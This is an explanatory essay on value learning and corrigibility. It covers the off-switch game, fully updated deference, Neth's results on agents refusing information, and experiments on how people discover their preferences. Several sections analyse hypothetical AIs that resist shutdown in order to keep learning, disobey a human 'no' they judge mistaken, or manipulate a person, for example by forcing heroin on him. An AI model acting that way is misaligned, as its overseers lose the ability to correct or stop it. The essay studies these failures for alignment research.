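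Taylor also described a machine that would manipulate the man whose values it is learning. It uses one model to predict what people say and another to interpret it. Suppose the predictive model correctly assigns probability 1 to the man saying he likes heroin once he has taken it. The interpretive model still treats reports as 80% reliable, so a "yes" raises the probability that he likes heroin from 40% to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. The machine then values giving him the drug at about 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 = 2.3, so it gives it to him. It expects its probability to rise from 40% to 73%, which violates conservation of expected ethics in the same way as the cake agent that knows what its programmer will say.

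Taylor thought this design very strange and said that, as far as she knew, nobody had advocated it. Armstrong said it was not what he meant, although he too described one model for predicting behaviour and another for inferring values from it. Christiano agreed with Taylor that using two models was odd. It may be less odd in practice, because an engineer who trains an accurate predictor of people's answers and adds a simple rule for turning answers into rewards has built something close to this design.

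Armstrong's own version assumes that people always choose what is best for them. The machine can predict that a man will ask for more heroin if he is forced to take it, and won't ask for any otherwise. If both choices are rational, he must like heroin when it has been forced on him. By the same assumption, a person who reports perfect happiness at gunpoint must enjoy being threatened. Such a machine may force heroin on people and treat this as satisfying a preference they had all along.

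By the 2020 definitions, this machine isn't rigging its learning process, because it treats the man's reward function as a fact it can't change. It has inferred that function from a terrible model of human behaviour. Christiano's reply therefore successfully defends the learning process, but Armstrong's example still shows that an assistance game with a bad model can produce the behaviour people fear from manipulation. Christiano also doubted that anyone would manage to build a good enough model. *Is CIRL a promising agenda* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) likewise says that nobody has a satisfactory account of how preferences relate to what a machine can observe.

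Uncertainty about the reward function may keep a machine from manipulating a person for a while. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) discusses this remedy, which Shah called temporary at best. Shah wrote that once the machine had learned as much as it could about the reward, it would start manipulating the person.

A good model of the person may not be enough either if the participants can see only part of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants that share the human's reward function but can still have reasons to interfere with observations. Making such an assistant's learning uninfluenceable wouldn't remove those reasons, because the assistant isn't trying to change which reward function is correct.

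## The case that the motive to learn can fail or run out

Armstrong's agents avoid evidence because their designers gave them a bad rule for turning evidence into values. An agent with a good rule may still refuse free evidence, because Good's theorem also requires it to maximise expected utility, to hold exact probabilities and to be certain that it will update them by Bayes' rule. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that AI agents will meet all these conditions. An agent that does meet them can still run out of things to learn before it is sure of its values.

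### Refusing free evidence

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a decision theory for agents that care especially about bad outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser starts with the worst score an option could bring and adds each step up to a better score, multiplied by the probability of scoring at least that high. Buchak's theory lets an agent transform the probability before multiplying. If the agent squares the probability, a 50% chance of gaining 10 points counts for 2.5 points instead of 5.

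Suppose Alice squares probabilities in this way and can choose only between A, which scores 10 on $u_1$ and 0 on $u_2$, and C, which scores 6 on both. At 50/50, A is worth 2.5 to her, so she takes C. The adviser who is right 80% of the time then offers her a free verdict. If he names $u_1$, A will be worth 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 to her and she will take it. If he names $u_2$, she will keep C.

Before hearing him, she can work out what this plan would bring. There is a 10% chance that he wrongly names $u_1$ and she scores 0, a 50% chance that she keeps C and scores 6, and a 40% chance that she scores 10. She has a 90% chance of at least 6 points and a 40% chance of 4 more, so the plan is worth

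$$0.9^2 \times 6 + 0.4^2 \times 4 = 5.5$$

Alice can get 6 by taking C at once, so she refuses the advice. An expected-utility maximiser would value the same plan at 7 and accept. Alice refuses because the adviser might mislead her. She would listen to a perfect adviser, whose verdict would be worth 6 + 0.5² × 4 = 7 to her. Neth gives the same explanation for why agents like her avoid information.

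An agent with imprecise probabilities can also have a reason to refuse information. Suppose option A is worth 10 to Alice under $u_1$ and 0 otherwise, and a safe option is worth 4 either way. She is exactly 50% sure of $u_1$, but knows only that an adviser's accuracy is between 20% and 80%. If she judges each option by its lowest expected utility, she now prefers A, which is worth 5. Whichever function the adviser names, her probability for $u_1$ will then range from 20% to 80%. A's lowest expected utility will fall to 2, and she will switch to the safe option. She can foresee that listening will lead her to give up an option she now values at 5 for one worth 4, so she prefers not to listen.

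Designers could avoid both problems by building only expected-utility maximisers. Neth grants that this is reasonable, but points out that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want a machine acting for them to share their attitude.

Some philosophers count the refusal of free information as a reason to reject these rival decision theories. Neth replies in *Rational Aversion to Information* that ordinary expected-utility maximisers should sometimes refuse it too, because they may doubt that they will update correctly. In one of his examples, Ann can watch one toss of a coin before betting on the next. She doesn't know which way the coin is biased, and if the first toss lands heads, she should become two-thirds confident that the second will too. She can decline to bet, make a modest bet that wins or loses 1, or make a rash bet that wins 2 or loses 10.

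If Ann watches and updates correctly, she makes the modest bet, which is worth 1/3. But she gives probability $\varepsilon$ to overreacting, in which case she will make the rash bet, which is worth −2 at the correct odds. Watching therefore has an expected value of

$$\tfrac13(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon$$

This is negative if $\varepsilon$ is more than 1/7, or about 14%, in which case she would do better not to look. (In Neth's example, she becomes 90% confident when she overreacts, but the two bets tie at exactly 90%, so the example needs a slightly larger overreaction.) Not looking can be rational even if Ann wouldn't actually make the mistake, as long as she thinks she might.

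The same doubt can give Alice reason to avoid moral evidence. Suppose she again maximises expected utility and has all three of her original options. A philosopher who is right only 55% of the time offers to talk to her. If she gives his opinion its proper weight, she will still take C. If his eloquence leads her to give it too much weight, she will take the option he favours, which at the correct odds is worth 5.5, half a point less than C. The conversation can't help her and might hurt her, so she should decline it. Neth thinks it reasonable to avoid a manipulative person for this reason, even if everything the person says is true.

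Neth proves that if an agent gives any positive probability to not updating by Bayes' rule, there is some set of options for which it should refuse free information. Neth assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which option is really best. Under the same assumption, an agent's doubts about its updating never make information more valuable.

The theorem shows only that such a set of options exists, and a small doubt usually doesn't remove the motive to learn. If Ann puts her chance of overreacting at 5%, watching the coin is still worth about 0.22 points, compared with 0.33 if she had no doubt. Doubt reverses the decision to learn when the evidence is of little use or the possible mistake is serious.

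An AI also has reasons to doubt that it will update correctly. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real system can at best approximate it. Neth adds that any physical system can malfunction, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably know this. Correct updating is also harder to define for moral evidence. Unlike Ann, who can calculate how much one toss should change her beliefs, Alice has no agreed way to calculate how much an argument about animal suffering should change hers.

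### Hearing an answer and obeying it

In the off-switch game, a robot that asks for permission must also obey the answer. Neth shows that this matters when the answer can be wrong. He uses the version of Russell's hotel example in which the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5.

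Now suppose that whatever she prefers, there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the robot receives the opposite answer. She may have misspoken, or the robot may have misheard her. There is a 90% chance that she wants the booking, which is then worth 45 on average. Otherwise it is worth −5 on average. Obeying the answer is therefore worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

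This is less than 40 when $\varepsilon$ is more than 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, which matches Neth's threshold. Above that rate, the robot does better by booking without asking.

But the robot could also listen to the answer and then decide for itself. The next table compares this with having to obey.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Book at once | Ask and obey | Ask, then choose freely |
|---|---|---|---|
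| 0% | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.68 | 40 |
| 10% | 40 | 36.4 | 40 |

At 2%, the robot hears "no" 11.6% of the time. About 15% of those answers are mistakes that would cancel bookings worth 45 on average, and the rest would cancel bookings worth −5 on average. After a "no", the booking is therefore still worth about 2.8 on average, so a robot that is free to choose will make it anyway and will score 40 whether or not it asks.

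The example is consistent with Good's theorem. A robot that maximises expected utility and trusts its own updating never expects to lose by hearing the answer, but it can expect to lose by promising to obey, because the promise removes the option of booking after a "no". Above 1.2%, hearing the answer gains it nothing, so it won't ask if asking carries any penalty.

The threshold depends heavily on what the robot already believes. With Russell's original range of −40 to 60, the robot should obey as long as fewer than about 31% of answers are wrong. With a range of −1 to 99, it should stop obeying once more than about 0.01% are wrong. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, a robot can be confident enough that it should stop obeying.

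Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. He extends the worry to a case from Russell's book, in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident enough in the plan and slightly doubtful of people's answers would go ahead without asking.

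Neth also does not think designers should make the robot treat every answer as accurate. People lie about their preferences, deceive themselves and mislead others for strategic reasons. A machine that ignored these possibilities would be bad at many tasks that involve people, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

### When little is left to learn

In the hotel example, the robot's motive to ask shrinks as it becomes more confident. michaelcohen makes a related point about value learners in general. People expect an agent that is unsure of its utility function to act cautiously until it knows more. In his view, this intuition is really about how much the agent expects to learn. He measures this by expected information gain, the average over possible future observations of

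$$\sum_i P(U_i \mid \text{later}) \,\log_2 \frac{P(U_i \mid \text{later})}{P(U_i \mid \text{now})}$$

When Alice is at 50/50 and about to hear the 80% adviser, her expected information gain is about 0.28 bits, the same as the mutual information. If she expects to hear nothing relevant, it is zero, even though she is as uncertain as possible between the two functions. He suggests that anyone whose safety proposal relies on uncertainty about utility should think about expected information gain instead.

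Expected information gain is a better guide to behaviour than uncertainty, but it still isn't enough to make an agent cautious. When C scores 11, even a full bit of information doesn't change what Alice does. If the expected gain is zero, though, the evidence is worth nothing to her, because she expects no change in her probabilities.

On average, evidence also can't remove more uncertainty than the agent starts with. Alice starts with 1 bit. If she consults a series of advisers who are each right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent, the first supplies 0.28 bits on average, the second 0.18 and the third 0.13. All later advisers combined, however many there are, can supply only about 0.41 bits on average.

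michaelcohen cites a theorem that expected information gain goes to zero along the course of action an agent actually follows. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, prove a result of this sort for Inq, an agent they designed to be curious about its environment. Inq considers "expeditions", which are plans for its next few actions, and finds the most informative expedition of each length. It then explores with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap. They prove that the probability of following any given expedition tends to zero with probability 1, because there is only a finite amount of information to gain.

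The result requires that the true environment be among those the agent considers, and that the agent's prior give each of them a nonzero probability and have finite entropy. The theorem is about environments, but it also applies to values when the correct utility function depends only on the environment, as in uninfluenceable learning. This is because an observation can't give more information about one feature of the environment than about the environment as a whole.

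*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses a similar argument for an agent that explores by following a mentor's policy. The more the agent expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to follow the mentor. Since it can't gain infinite information from a finite start, its probability of following the mentor can exceed any fixed level only finitely many times.

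These long-run results don't show how soon learning stops. michaelcohen had written that the gain disappears "pretty fast", and Shah asked where the theorem showed this. michaelcohen replied that it didn't show the rate, but that he believed the gain summed over all time was finite, so the gain at time $t$ would shrink faster than $1/t$. A finite sum doesn't guarantee this, because the information might come in rare bursts. If an agent expects a quarter of a bit on day 10, an eighth on day 1,000, a sixteenth on day 100,000, and so on, the total is finite, but each burst is larger relative to $1/t$ than the one before.

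An ordinary utility maximiser can also stop learning while there is still plenty to learn, because it won't explore when it expects to lose more utility by exploring than it gains. The breakfast robot, for example, has no reason to find out on a guest's last morning whether she prefers tea or coffee. Inq keeps some chance of trying every expedition, so it doesn't leave evidence unexplored in this way.

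An agent that has stopped learning may still be quite unsure. Suppose all of Alice's advisers got their opinions from the same book, which is right 80% of the time. After the first adviser names $u_1$, the others only repeat him, so she stays 80% confident in $u_1$. She still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, but she expects no more evidence, so the proof about Alice and Bob applies to her again. She acts like an agent maximising the fixed utility function $0.8u_1 + 0.2u_2$. She takes A, which she values at 8, and has no reason to consult another adviser, although there is a 20% chance that A is worth nothing.

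What the agent believes when it stops learning therefore matters a great deal. michaelcohen concluded that the agent would need a good grasp of its true utility function by then, and suggested that it might need enough evidence to identify the best policy. Shah thought this too strict, since a household robot doesn't need to find the optimal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

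### Fully updated deference

In his argument about "fully updated deference", Yudkowsky says that an AI's uncertainty about its utility function can't be relied on to make it let people switch it off. If people know something about that function that the AI doesn't, he argues, the AI would do better to learn what they know and then act on it than to let them stop it. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no further reason to defer to them.

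*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI takes this as strong evidence against blue paperclips and is left with the other two, which it finds equally likely.

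To work out what the AI should do next, suppose the right product is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. Suppose also that if the AI is switched off, people will later achieve 6 points, as measured by whichever theory is correct.

| What the AI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Makes only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 5 |
| Makes half of each | 5 |
| Lets people switch it off | 6 |
| Stays on, finds out which theory is correct, then acts on it | 10 |

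Without the last option, the AI would let itself be switched off. The numbers are the same as in Alice's choice among A, B and C, with being switched off in place of C, the safe compromise. Alice would gain 4 points from a perfect adviser, and the AI would gain the same 4 points by staying on to learn, which gives it a reason to resist. A strong motive to learn its own values can therefore make a machine harder to stop. The AI would accept being switched off only if staying on to learn lost it more than 4 points.

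An AI can resist before it has finished learning. In an exchange with Russell that the essay quotes, Yudkowsky writes that an AI stops exploring when it expects that further evidence won't resolve its remaining uncertainty, which may be well before it is certain. It can foresee reaching that point and will protect itself in the meantime so that it can act when it gets there.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn its utility function from people. Yudkowsky thinks that belief would also remove its reason to defer. The AI lets people take over because it expects them to act well according to the correct function, whichever candidate that is. If their actions depend on which function is correct, the AI can learn it by watching them. If they would act much the same in every case, with fairly good results according to every candidate, a more capable AI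 could probably find an action that is better according to every candidate and take that instead.

Russell replied that the off-switch theorem covers this case. "Keep observing" is an action, so the AI can announce it and give people the chance to object, and it should prefer to do so unless it is already certain what they will decide. He saw no problem with letting the AI keep observing if that is guaranteed to be harmless.

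But the theorem assumes that people press the switch only when that is better by the AI's true utility function. Once the AI suspects that they may press it by mistake, it is like Neth's robot when that robot doubts a "no". Learning can then make the robot less willing to obey. Suppose it first estimates that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, then narrows this to between 30 and 50. It will now take any "no" to be an error, and it will disobey unless the error rate is zero. This is harmless if the new estimate is right.

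Ivan Vendrov, who defends the use of uncertainty about utility, focuses on that condition. In the standard example, the AI assigns zero probability to the true human utility function. He proposes setting that problem aside by assuming that the true function is among the AI's candidates. He argues that if the AI then refuses to be switched off because it believes this would be bad for people, its refusal serves them unless that belief is false. A bug in its code could cause a false belief, but he points out that bugs threaten almost any approach to alignment. He takes more seriously the worry that competition will lead developers to select systems for their ability to act, at the expense of accurate beliefs. Such systems might stop seeking evidence too early.

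Shah doesn't find the argument about fully updated deference very compelling either. If designers could give an AI a distribution over utility functions that included the true one, and a correct way of interpreting evidence about it, he would be content for the AI to maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent people from switching it off. He would call this system aligned but not corrigible, meaning it would want what people want but not let them correct it.

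Christiano agrees with more of Yudkowsky's argument. He thinks uncertainty about utility alone won't keep an AI open to correction once it has updated on all the evidence. Designers would still need a learning procedure that gave the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers are interested in correctable machines because they doubt that anyone can find such a procedure and want protection if the procedure used is wrong. Vendrov's assumption removes the problem they most want to solve. But Christiano also allows that one could be optimistic if an AI would take a long time to exhaust the evidence. An AI that still has much to learn from people might defer to them for as long as deference matters.

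### When the true utility function is missing

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which a designer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes a value learner's incentive to follow an instruction to shut down. Shah cited the paper on the difficulty of creating a distribution that is guaranteed to include the true reward function.

A robot might think it equally likely that its user loves a hotel or mildly likes it. It believes that a user who loves the hotel would refuse the booking by mistake 5% of the time, and that one who mildly likes it would do so 20% of the time. The user actually hates the hotel, but the designers left that possibility out. She refuses five times. The robot calculates that each refusal is four times as likely if she mildly likes the hotel than if she loves it, so the odds that she mildly likes it rise to about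 1,000 to 1.

The robot's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.01 bits, so by its own measure it has almost nothing left to learn, and it books the hotel. More refusals would only make it more confident that she mildly likes the place, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a theory that started with zero probability. The robot responded to all the evidence she gave it, and it was willing to ask her again if it thought the answer could matter.

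Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely a serious error of this kind is. Russell thought the paperclip example depended on a prior that no sensible designer would choose, one that ruled out everything except tiling the universe with office supplies. He added that maximising a slightly wrong utility function might not matter much. If people still received 99.9% of the possible utility, they would probably be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

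Yudkowsky answered that with any learning rule people know how to state, the AI would stop looking for evidence while its average utility function was still very far from human values. According to the essay, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. The theorems about information can't settle this, because they imply that a value learner's expected gain from learning more eventually runs out if the truth is among its candidates, but they don't show whether it is.

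Carey responds by looking for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, designers might need to verify only one small module instead of the entire prior and set of reward functions. He also discusses why simple attempts to guarantee this within value learning run into difficulties.

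## Inferring the motive from what an agent pays for and keeps open

An observer can't tell Alice from Bob by their choices when no moral evidence is available, but can tell them apart by who buys when an adviser offers to sell his verdict. A perfect adviser's verdict is worth 4 points to Alice and nothing to Bob, so at a price of 3 points Alice buys it and Bob doesn't.

### What a price reveals

If a person chooses well, she gives up points for a signal only when it is worth at least that many to her, and declines only when it is worth no more than the points asked. Someone who would give up 3 points for the verdict but not 5 therefore values it at between 3 and 5 points. Accepting it for free shows only that its value to her isn't negative. By Good's theorem, its value to Bob isn't negative either, and he may accept a free verdict out of politeness.

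These are bounds on what the signal is worth, and the observer needs more to say how unsure the person is. Suppose the observer knows how the options score and knows that the person trusts the adviser completely. If she is a value learner who gives $u_1$ probability $p$, the verdict is worth

$$10 - \max\big(10p,\; 10(1-p),\; 6\big)$$

If she pays 3, $p$ must lie between 30% and 70%. If she refuses to pay 3, she could be Bob, or a value learner who is already 80% sure of $u_1$ and would pay only 2.

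If she takes C without advice, she must weight each function between 40% and 60%, and a value learner with those weights would pay up to 4 for certainty. So if she won't pay even 1 for the verdict, she isn't a value learner who trusts the adviser, though she may be one who doesn't trust him. If she gives the functions equal weight and thinks he is right 70% of the time, his verdict is worth exactly 1 to her. An observer therefore has to measure her trust separately, perhaps by letting her bet on his answers to questions that can be checked later.

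### Other reasons to pay

Bob might also buy the verdict because the philosopher may know something about C's chance of failing, because he is curious, or because he wants people to think him conscientious. Or he may not have noticed that some ways of doing C are better than others, in which case, by London and Mohseni's theorem, he gains from thinking about it. For each of these motives, there is a comparison in which he and Alice would choose differently.

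| Why Bob might pay | What the observer varies | Alice | Bob, with this motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants ordinary facts | Supplies all those facts before offering the verdict | Still pays | Stops paying |
| He is curious | Leaves only one option to choose | Stops paying | Still pays |
| He wants a good reputation | Makes the offer in private | Still pays | Stops paying |
| He hasn't examined his options | Describes every version of each option first | Still pays | Stops paying |

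Real people have several motives at once, so the observer has to compare how much they pay in different situations. If someone pays 5 for the verdict when A, B and C are all available, and 1.5 when she can only have C, the natural estimate is that she pays the extra 3.5 because the verdict helps her choose. That estimate assumes she is equally curious both times, but people tend to be more curious about information they can use.

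Acierno, Liang and colleagues, in *Curiosity is linked to information seeking in the moral domain*, provide evidence that the rival motives are real. They showed 525 American adults three descriptions of acts by famous people, each with one good and one bad result. One described the singer Akon's lighting initiative, which supported authoritarian regimes but started renewable energy projects in Africa. Participants could then click on up to 100 avatars, each revealing another person's moral judgement of the act. Every click took at least three seconds and earned them nothing, and none of their decisions depended on the answers.

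People who said they were more curious clicked more, and so did people who were less confident. Both results replicated in a second experiment with 544 participants, where people more willing to share their moral judgement with others also clicked more. This fits a concern for reputation, although the experiment didn't compare public with private searches.

The result about confidence is weaker evidence of value learning than it looks. In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence before searching, but the rating was about their estimate of how many Americans would approve of the act, an ordinary fact they could learn directly from the avatars. Better evidence for value learning is that less confident people also revised their own moral judgements more. Greater curiosity didn't predict any such revision, so much of the clicking may have had little to do with people working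 out their values.

### Keeping options open

People also pay to postpone a choice. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among "opportunity sets", or menus, from which a person later picks one item. If she already knows what she will want, a menu is worth as much as its best item. Kreps also allowed for a person who likes flexibility, who finds a menu at least as good as any part of it and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

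Suppose Alice will learn tomorrow which utility function is correct, and today she has to pick the menu she will then choose from. A menu $M$ is worth

$$V(M) = \sum_i p_i \max_{x \in M} U_i(x)$$

The menu {A, B} is worth 10 points to Alice because she will take whichever option turns out to be right. C is worth only 6 to her, so she doesn't commit to it. Bob also values C at 6, but he values {A, B} at 5, so he commits to C. The full menu {A, B, C} is also worth 10 to Alice, so she would pay up to 4 points to keep it open instead of settling on C today. She would pay the same amount for the perfect adviser, because both let her choose after she learns instead of before.

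Unless she expects the news to arrive in time, each menu is worth only its best item to her, and she behaves like Bob. A person who is sure of her values can also want flexibility because she expects her mood to vary. Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), in *Learning the Krepsian State*, contrast learning one's tastes with passing changes in taste, such as whether one will feel like fish or steak this evening. Paying for a larger menu shows that a person expects her ranking to depend on something she doesn't know yet, but it doesn't show whether that is a moral fact or her appetite.

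Menu choices in Kreps's model don't even reveal which rankings the person choosing considers possible. Piermont and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, in which a person cares only about how many items a menu has. If the items are tea, coffee and juice, either of the following sets of possible rankings explains her choices.

| One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|
| Tea, then coffee, then juice | Tea, then juice, then coffee |
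| Coffee, then juice, then tea | Coffee, then tea, then juice |
| Juice, then tea, then coffee | Juice, then coffee, then tea |

If a drink scores 3, 2 or 1 for its place in each ranking, a menu's value is the sum of the best available score in each of the three rows. Under both explanations, any single drink is worth 6, any pair 8 and all three 9, so no choice between these menus can show which explanation is right.

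Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, avoided this problem by letting menus contain lotteries over items. An observer can design a lottery that a person would pick under only one of her possible tastes. If she will pay to add that lottery to her menu, she must think that taste is possible.

Piermont and colleagues do it without lotteries, by using plans that cover several days. Suppose every plan gives her tea or coffee on Monday, tea or juice on Tuesday, coffee or juice on Wednesday, and tea from then on. Her menu has three plans, which begin as follows:

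- tea, tea, coffee;
- coffee, juice, coffee;
- tea, juice, juice.

These are the best plans for the three rankings in the table's left column. If those are the rankings she has in mind, she gains nothing from adding a plan that begins tea, tea, juice. That plan is best for someone who ranks tea first, juice second and coffee third, so a person with the right-hand column in mind would pay to add it. The method works only if her ranking stays the same from day to day, and it recovers the order of her tastes but not their strength.

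### Probability or strength of taste

Even when menus include lotteries, choices between them don't separate how likely the person thinks a taste is from how strong the taste would be. Sadowski (2013) gives a short proof in *Contingent preference for flexibility*. If the probability of each taste changes from $p_i$ to $\hat p_i$ and its utility function $U_i$ is multiplied by $p_i / \hat p_i$, the product of the two is still $p_i U_i$, so the value of every menu stays the same.

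Let Eve give $u_1$ a probability of 80%, and rescale the functions accordingly.

| | Alice | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $u_1$ | 50% | 80% |
| A, if $u_1$ is correct | 10 | 6.25 |
| B, if $u_2$ is correct | 10 | 25 |
| C, if $u_1$ is correct | 6 | 3.75 |
| C, if $u_2$ is correct | 6 | 15 |
| Value of committing to A | 5 | 5 |
| Value of committing to C | 6 | 6 |
| Value of the menu {A, B} | 10 | 10 |

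Alice and Eve make the same choice between any two menus, but given the menu {A, B}, Alice expects to end up with A half the time and Eve expects to do so 80% of the time. This difference is often harmless for a helper who wants to give them the right option, but it matters to someone who wants to forecast what they will do.

Sadowski's solution requires a public event that is related to the person's tastes. His example is a retailer who signs a supply contract before she knows what demand will be. The contract's terms can't depend on demand, which only she will observe, but they can depend on consumer confidence, which everyone can see.

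For Alice, the public event could be an adviser's published verdict. Suppose everyone knows that he is equally likely to name either function, and that Alice will find out the truth before she chooses. An observer offers to raise A's chance of success, which matters to Alice only if $u_1$ is correct. She is indifferent between an extra 5 percentage points if the adviser names $u_1$ and an extra 20 if he names $u_2$. She must therefore think $u_1$ is four times as likely after the first verdict as after the second. The observer doesn't need to know how much she would care about A, because that affects both offers equally.

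If the same test with B gives the opposite ratio, one to four, the two ratios determine her probabilities. Let $x$ be her probability for $u_1$ after the adviser names $u_2$. Then $1 - 4x = (1 - x)/4$, so $x$ is 20%, and her probability for $u_1$ after he names $u_1$ is 80%. Eve couldn't give both of these answers, because her two probabilities have to average 80%.

The calculation assumes that the verdict changes what Alice believes but not how strongly she would feel about A or B. Sadowski proves that this assumption doesn't restrict the choices people make before the event, so an observer who sees only those choices can't check the assumption.

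Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, recovers probabilities from small menus that resemble financial options, each containing one item of uncertain worth and one of known worth. In the running example, suppose Alice buys a menu containing A and an item that scores $k$ whichever function is correct. She will take A if $u_1$ is correct and the other item if $u_2$ is.

| Score of the sure item | Worth of the menu to Alice | Worth of the menu to Bob |
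|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each point added to the sure item raises the menu's worth to Alice by half a point, because she expects to choose that item half the time. Her price therefore rises at a rate equal to the probability she gives to A turning out to be worth less than the sure item. Bob's price stays at 5 until the sure item is worth more than A, then rises by one point for each point added to the sure item.

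To get this result, Cooke assumes that there is a best outcome and a worst outcome, each with the same score under every possible taste, which fixes a common scale. If the sure item's scores under $u_1$ and $u_2$ changed along with Eve's other scores, she would price every one of these menus exactly as Alice does. Money may be a good enough scale for bus rides and phones, but an observer would still need a way to compare rival moral theories.

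### Trying things to find out

Observers rarely see people choose between menus, but Cooke shows that they often don't need to. He describes a commuter who knows how much she likes the bus and has never used Uber. She starts a new job tomorrow and will walk to it, so today is the last day she needs a ride, and she takes the bus. During the day she hears that she is staying in her old job for a few more weeks, and she goes home by Uber. The only change is that she can now use what she learns about Uber on later commutes.

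Suppose the bus is worth 5.5 and Uber is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7. For a single ride, the bus is better because Uber is worth 5 on average. Over two rides, taking the bus twice is worth 11. Trying Uber first is worth 5 on the first ride and, because the rider can then choose the better option, an average of (7 + 5.5)/2 = 6.25 on the second, for a total of 11.25. Someone with settled tastes who preferred the bus for one ride would have no reason to switch when there are two.

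Cooke defines experimentation by this kind of reversal. A person experiments if she prefers one item today whenever her later choice is already fixed, but prefers the other item today when her later choice is open. The first preference must hold whatever the fixed later choice is, which excludes people who simply like variety or stick to habits. The definition also excludes idle curiosity, since a curious person would try Uber on her last ride too. Observers can apply it without knowing the person's payoffs. For example, they could compare a doctor's prescriptions for two depressed patients with the same symptoms, only one of whom will return for regular visits. If the doctor gives the returning patient a drug that looks slightly worse for now, the doctor is probably trying to learn something.

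In Cooke's model, such a reversal proves that the person is unsure which of the two items she likes better, but she can also be unsure without reversing. If the bus is worth 6, trying Uber before one more ride is worth 5 + 6.5 = 11.5, which is less than the 12 she would get from two bus rides, so she stays on the bus despite being just as unsure about Uber. An observer who can vary the alternative will always be able to detect her doubt, however. If she were offered a sure thing worth 5.1 instead of the bus, she would try Uber as long as she had another ride to come.

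Some laboratory evidence suggests that people learn their tastes this way. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between musical styles that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar. People explored more at the start when the styles were unfamiliar, as one would expect if they were finding out what they liked. But people also kept exploring throughout when the styles were familiar, so exploration alone isn't enough to show that a person is still learning her tastes, and the difference between the two groups is better evidence.

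Learning can also stop early. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) models people who must give something up to sample a new item. Their choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would truly prefer. People are less likely to learn their preferences if they are impatient, poor or averse to risk, or if the items are rare or expensive. A shopper who has bought the same cheese for twenty years may know that she likes it best, or the price of the others may have kept her from trying them.

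Cooke's model has limited application to moral evidence, because his agent learns only by consuming things and one of his axioms rules out learning through introspection. Alice may settle the question between $u_1$ and $u_2$ by reading or thinking, without making a trial purchase that others could observe. Even a complete record of how she ranks different ways of exploring would not show everything she believes. Piermont and Teper (2019) prove in *Plans of Action* that such a ranking reveals a person's beliefs about each option separately, but not how she thinks the options are related.

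### How people judge what someone else knows

Young children make some of these inferences. In *Beliefs about desires*, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues tested four- and five-year-olds with two puppets who had both picked the same unusual fruit, such as a rambutan. In two of the experiments, the experimenter told the child which puppet knew how the fruits tasted. In the other two, the child had to work out which puppet hadn't known.

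| What the child heard | What the child had to say | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which puppet knew the fruits; one then said "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!" | Who said "Yum!" | 16 of 16 |
| Which puppet knew the fruits; one then changed its mind | Who changed its mind | 15 of 16 |
| One puppet said "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!" | Who hadn't known the taste | 12 of 16, and 12 of 16 in a repeat |
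| One puppet kept eating and the other switched fruit | Who hadn't known the taste | 13 of 16 |

In the experiments where one puppet said "Yum!", a child might have succeeded by pairing knowing with enjoying, since both sound good. That shortcut doesn't work when a puppet merely changes its mind, and most children still answered correctly. The samples were small, and the children knew that exactly one puppet was ignorant. This is also the easy version of the observer's problem, because the children saw or heard about how a puppet reacted after tasting the fruit.

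Adults can use someone's search for information as a clue to what that person knows and expects to learn, even before the search produces results. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, showed 40 adults an explorer who could collect a map before searching an island for treasure. The participants judged how much the explorer already knew and how informative the explorer thought the map was. Their answers correlated closely (0.86) with those of a computer model in which explorers weigh the information they would gain against the effort of getting it. The participants had to consider that an ignorant explorer might skip a map that took too much effort to collect, and that a knowledgeable one might pick up a map that was on the way.

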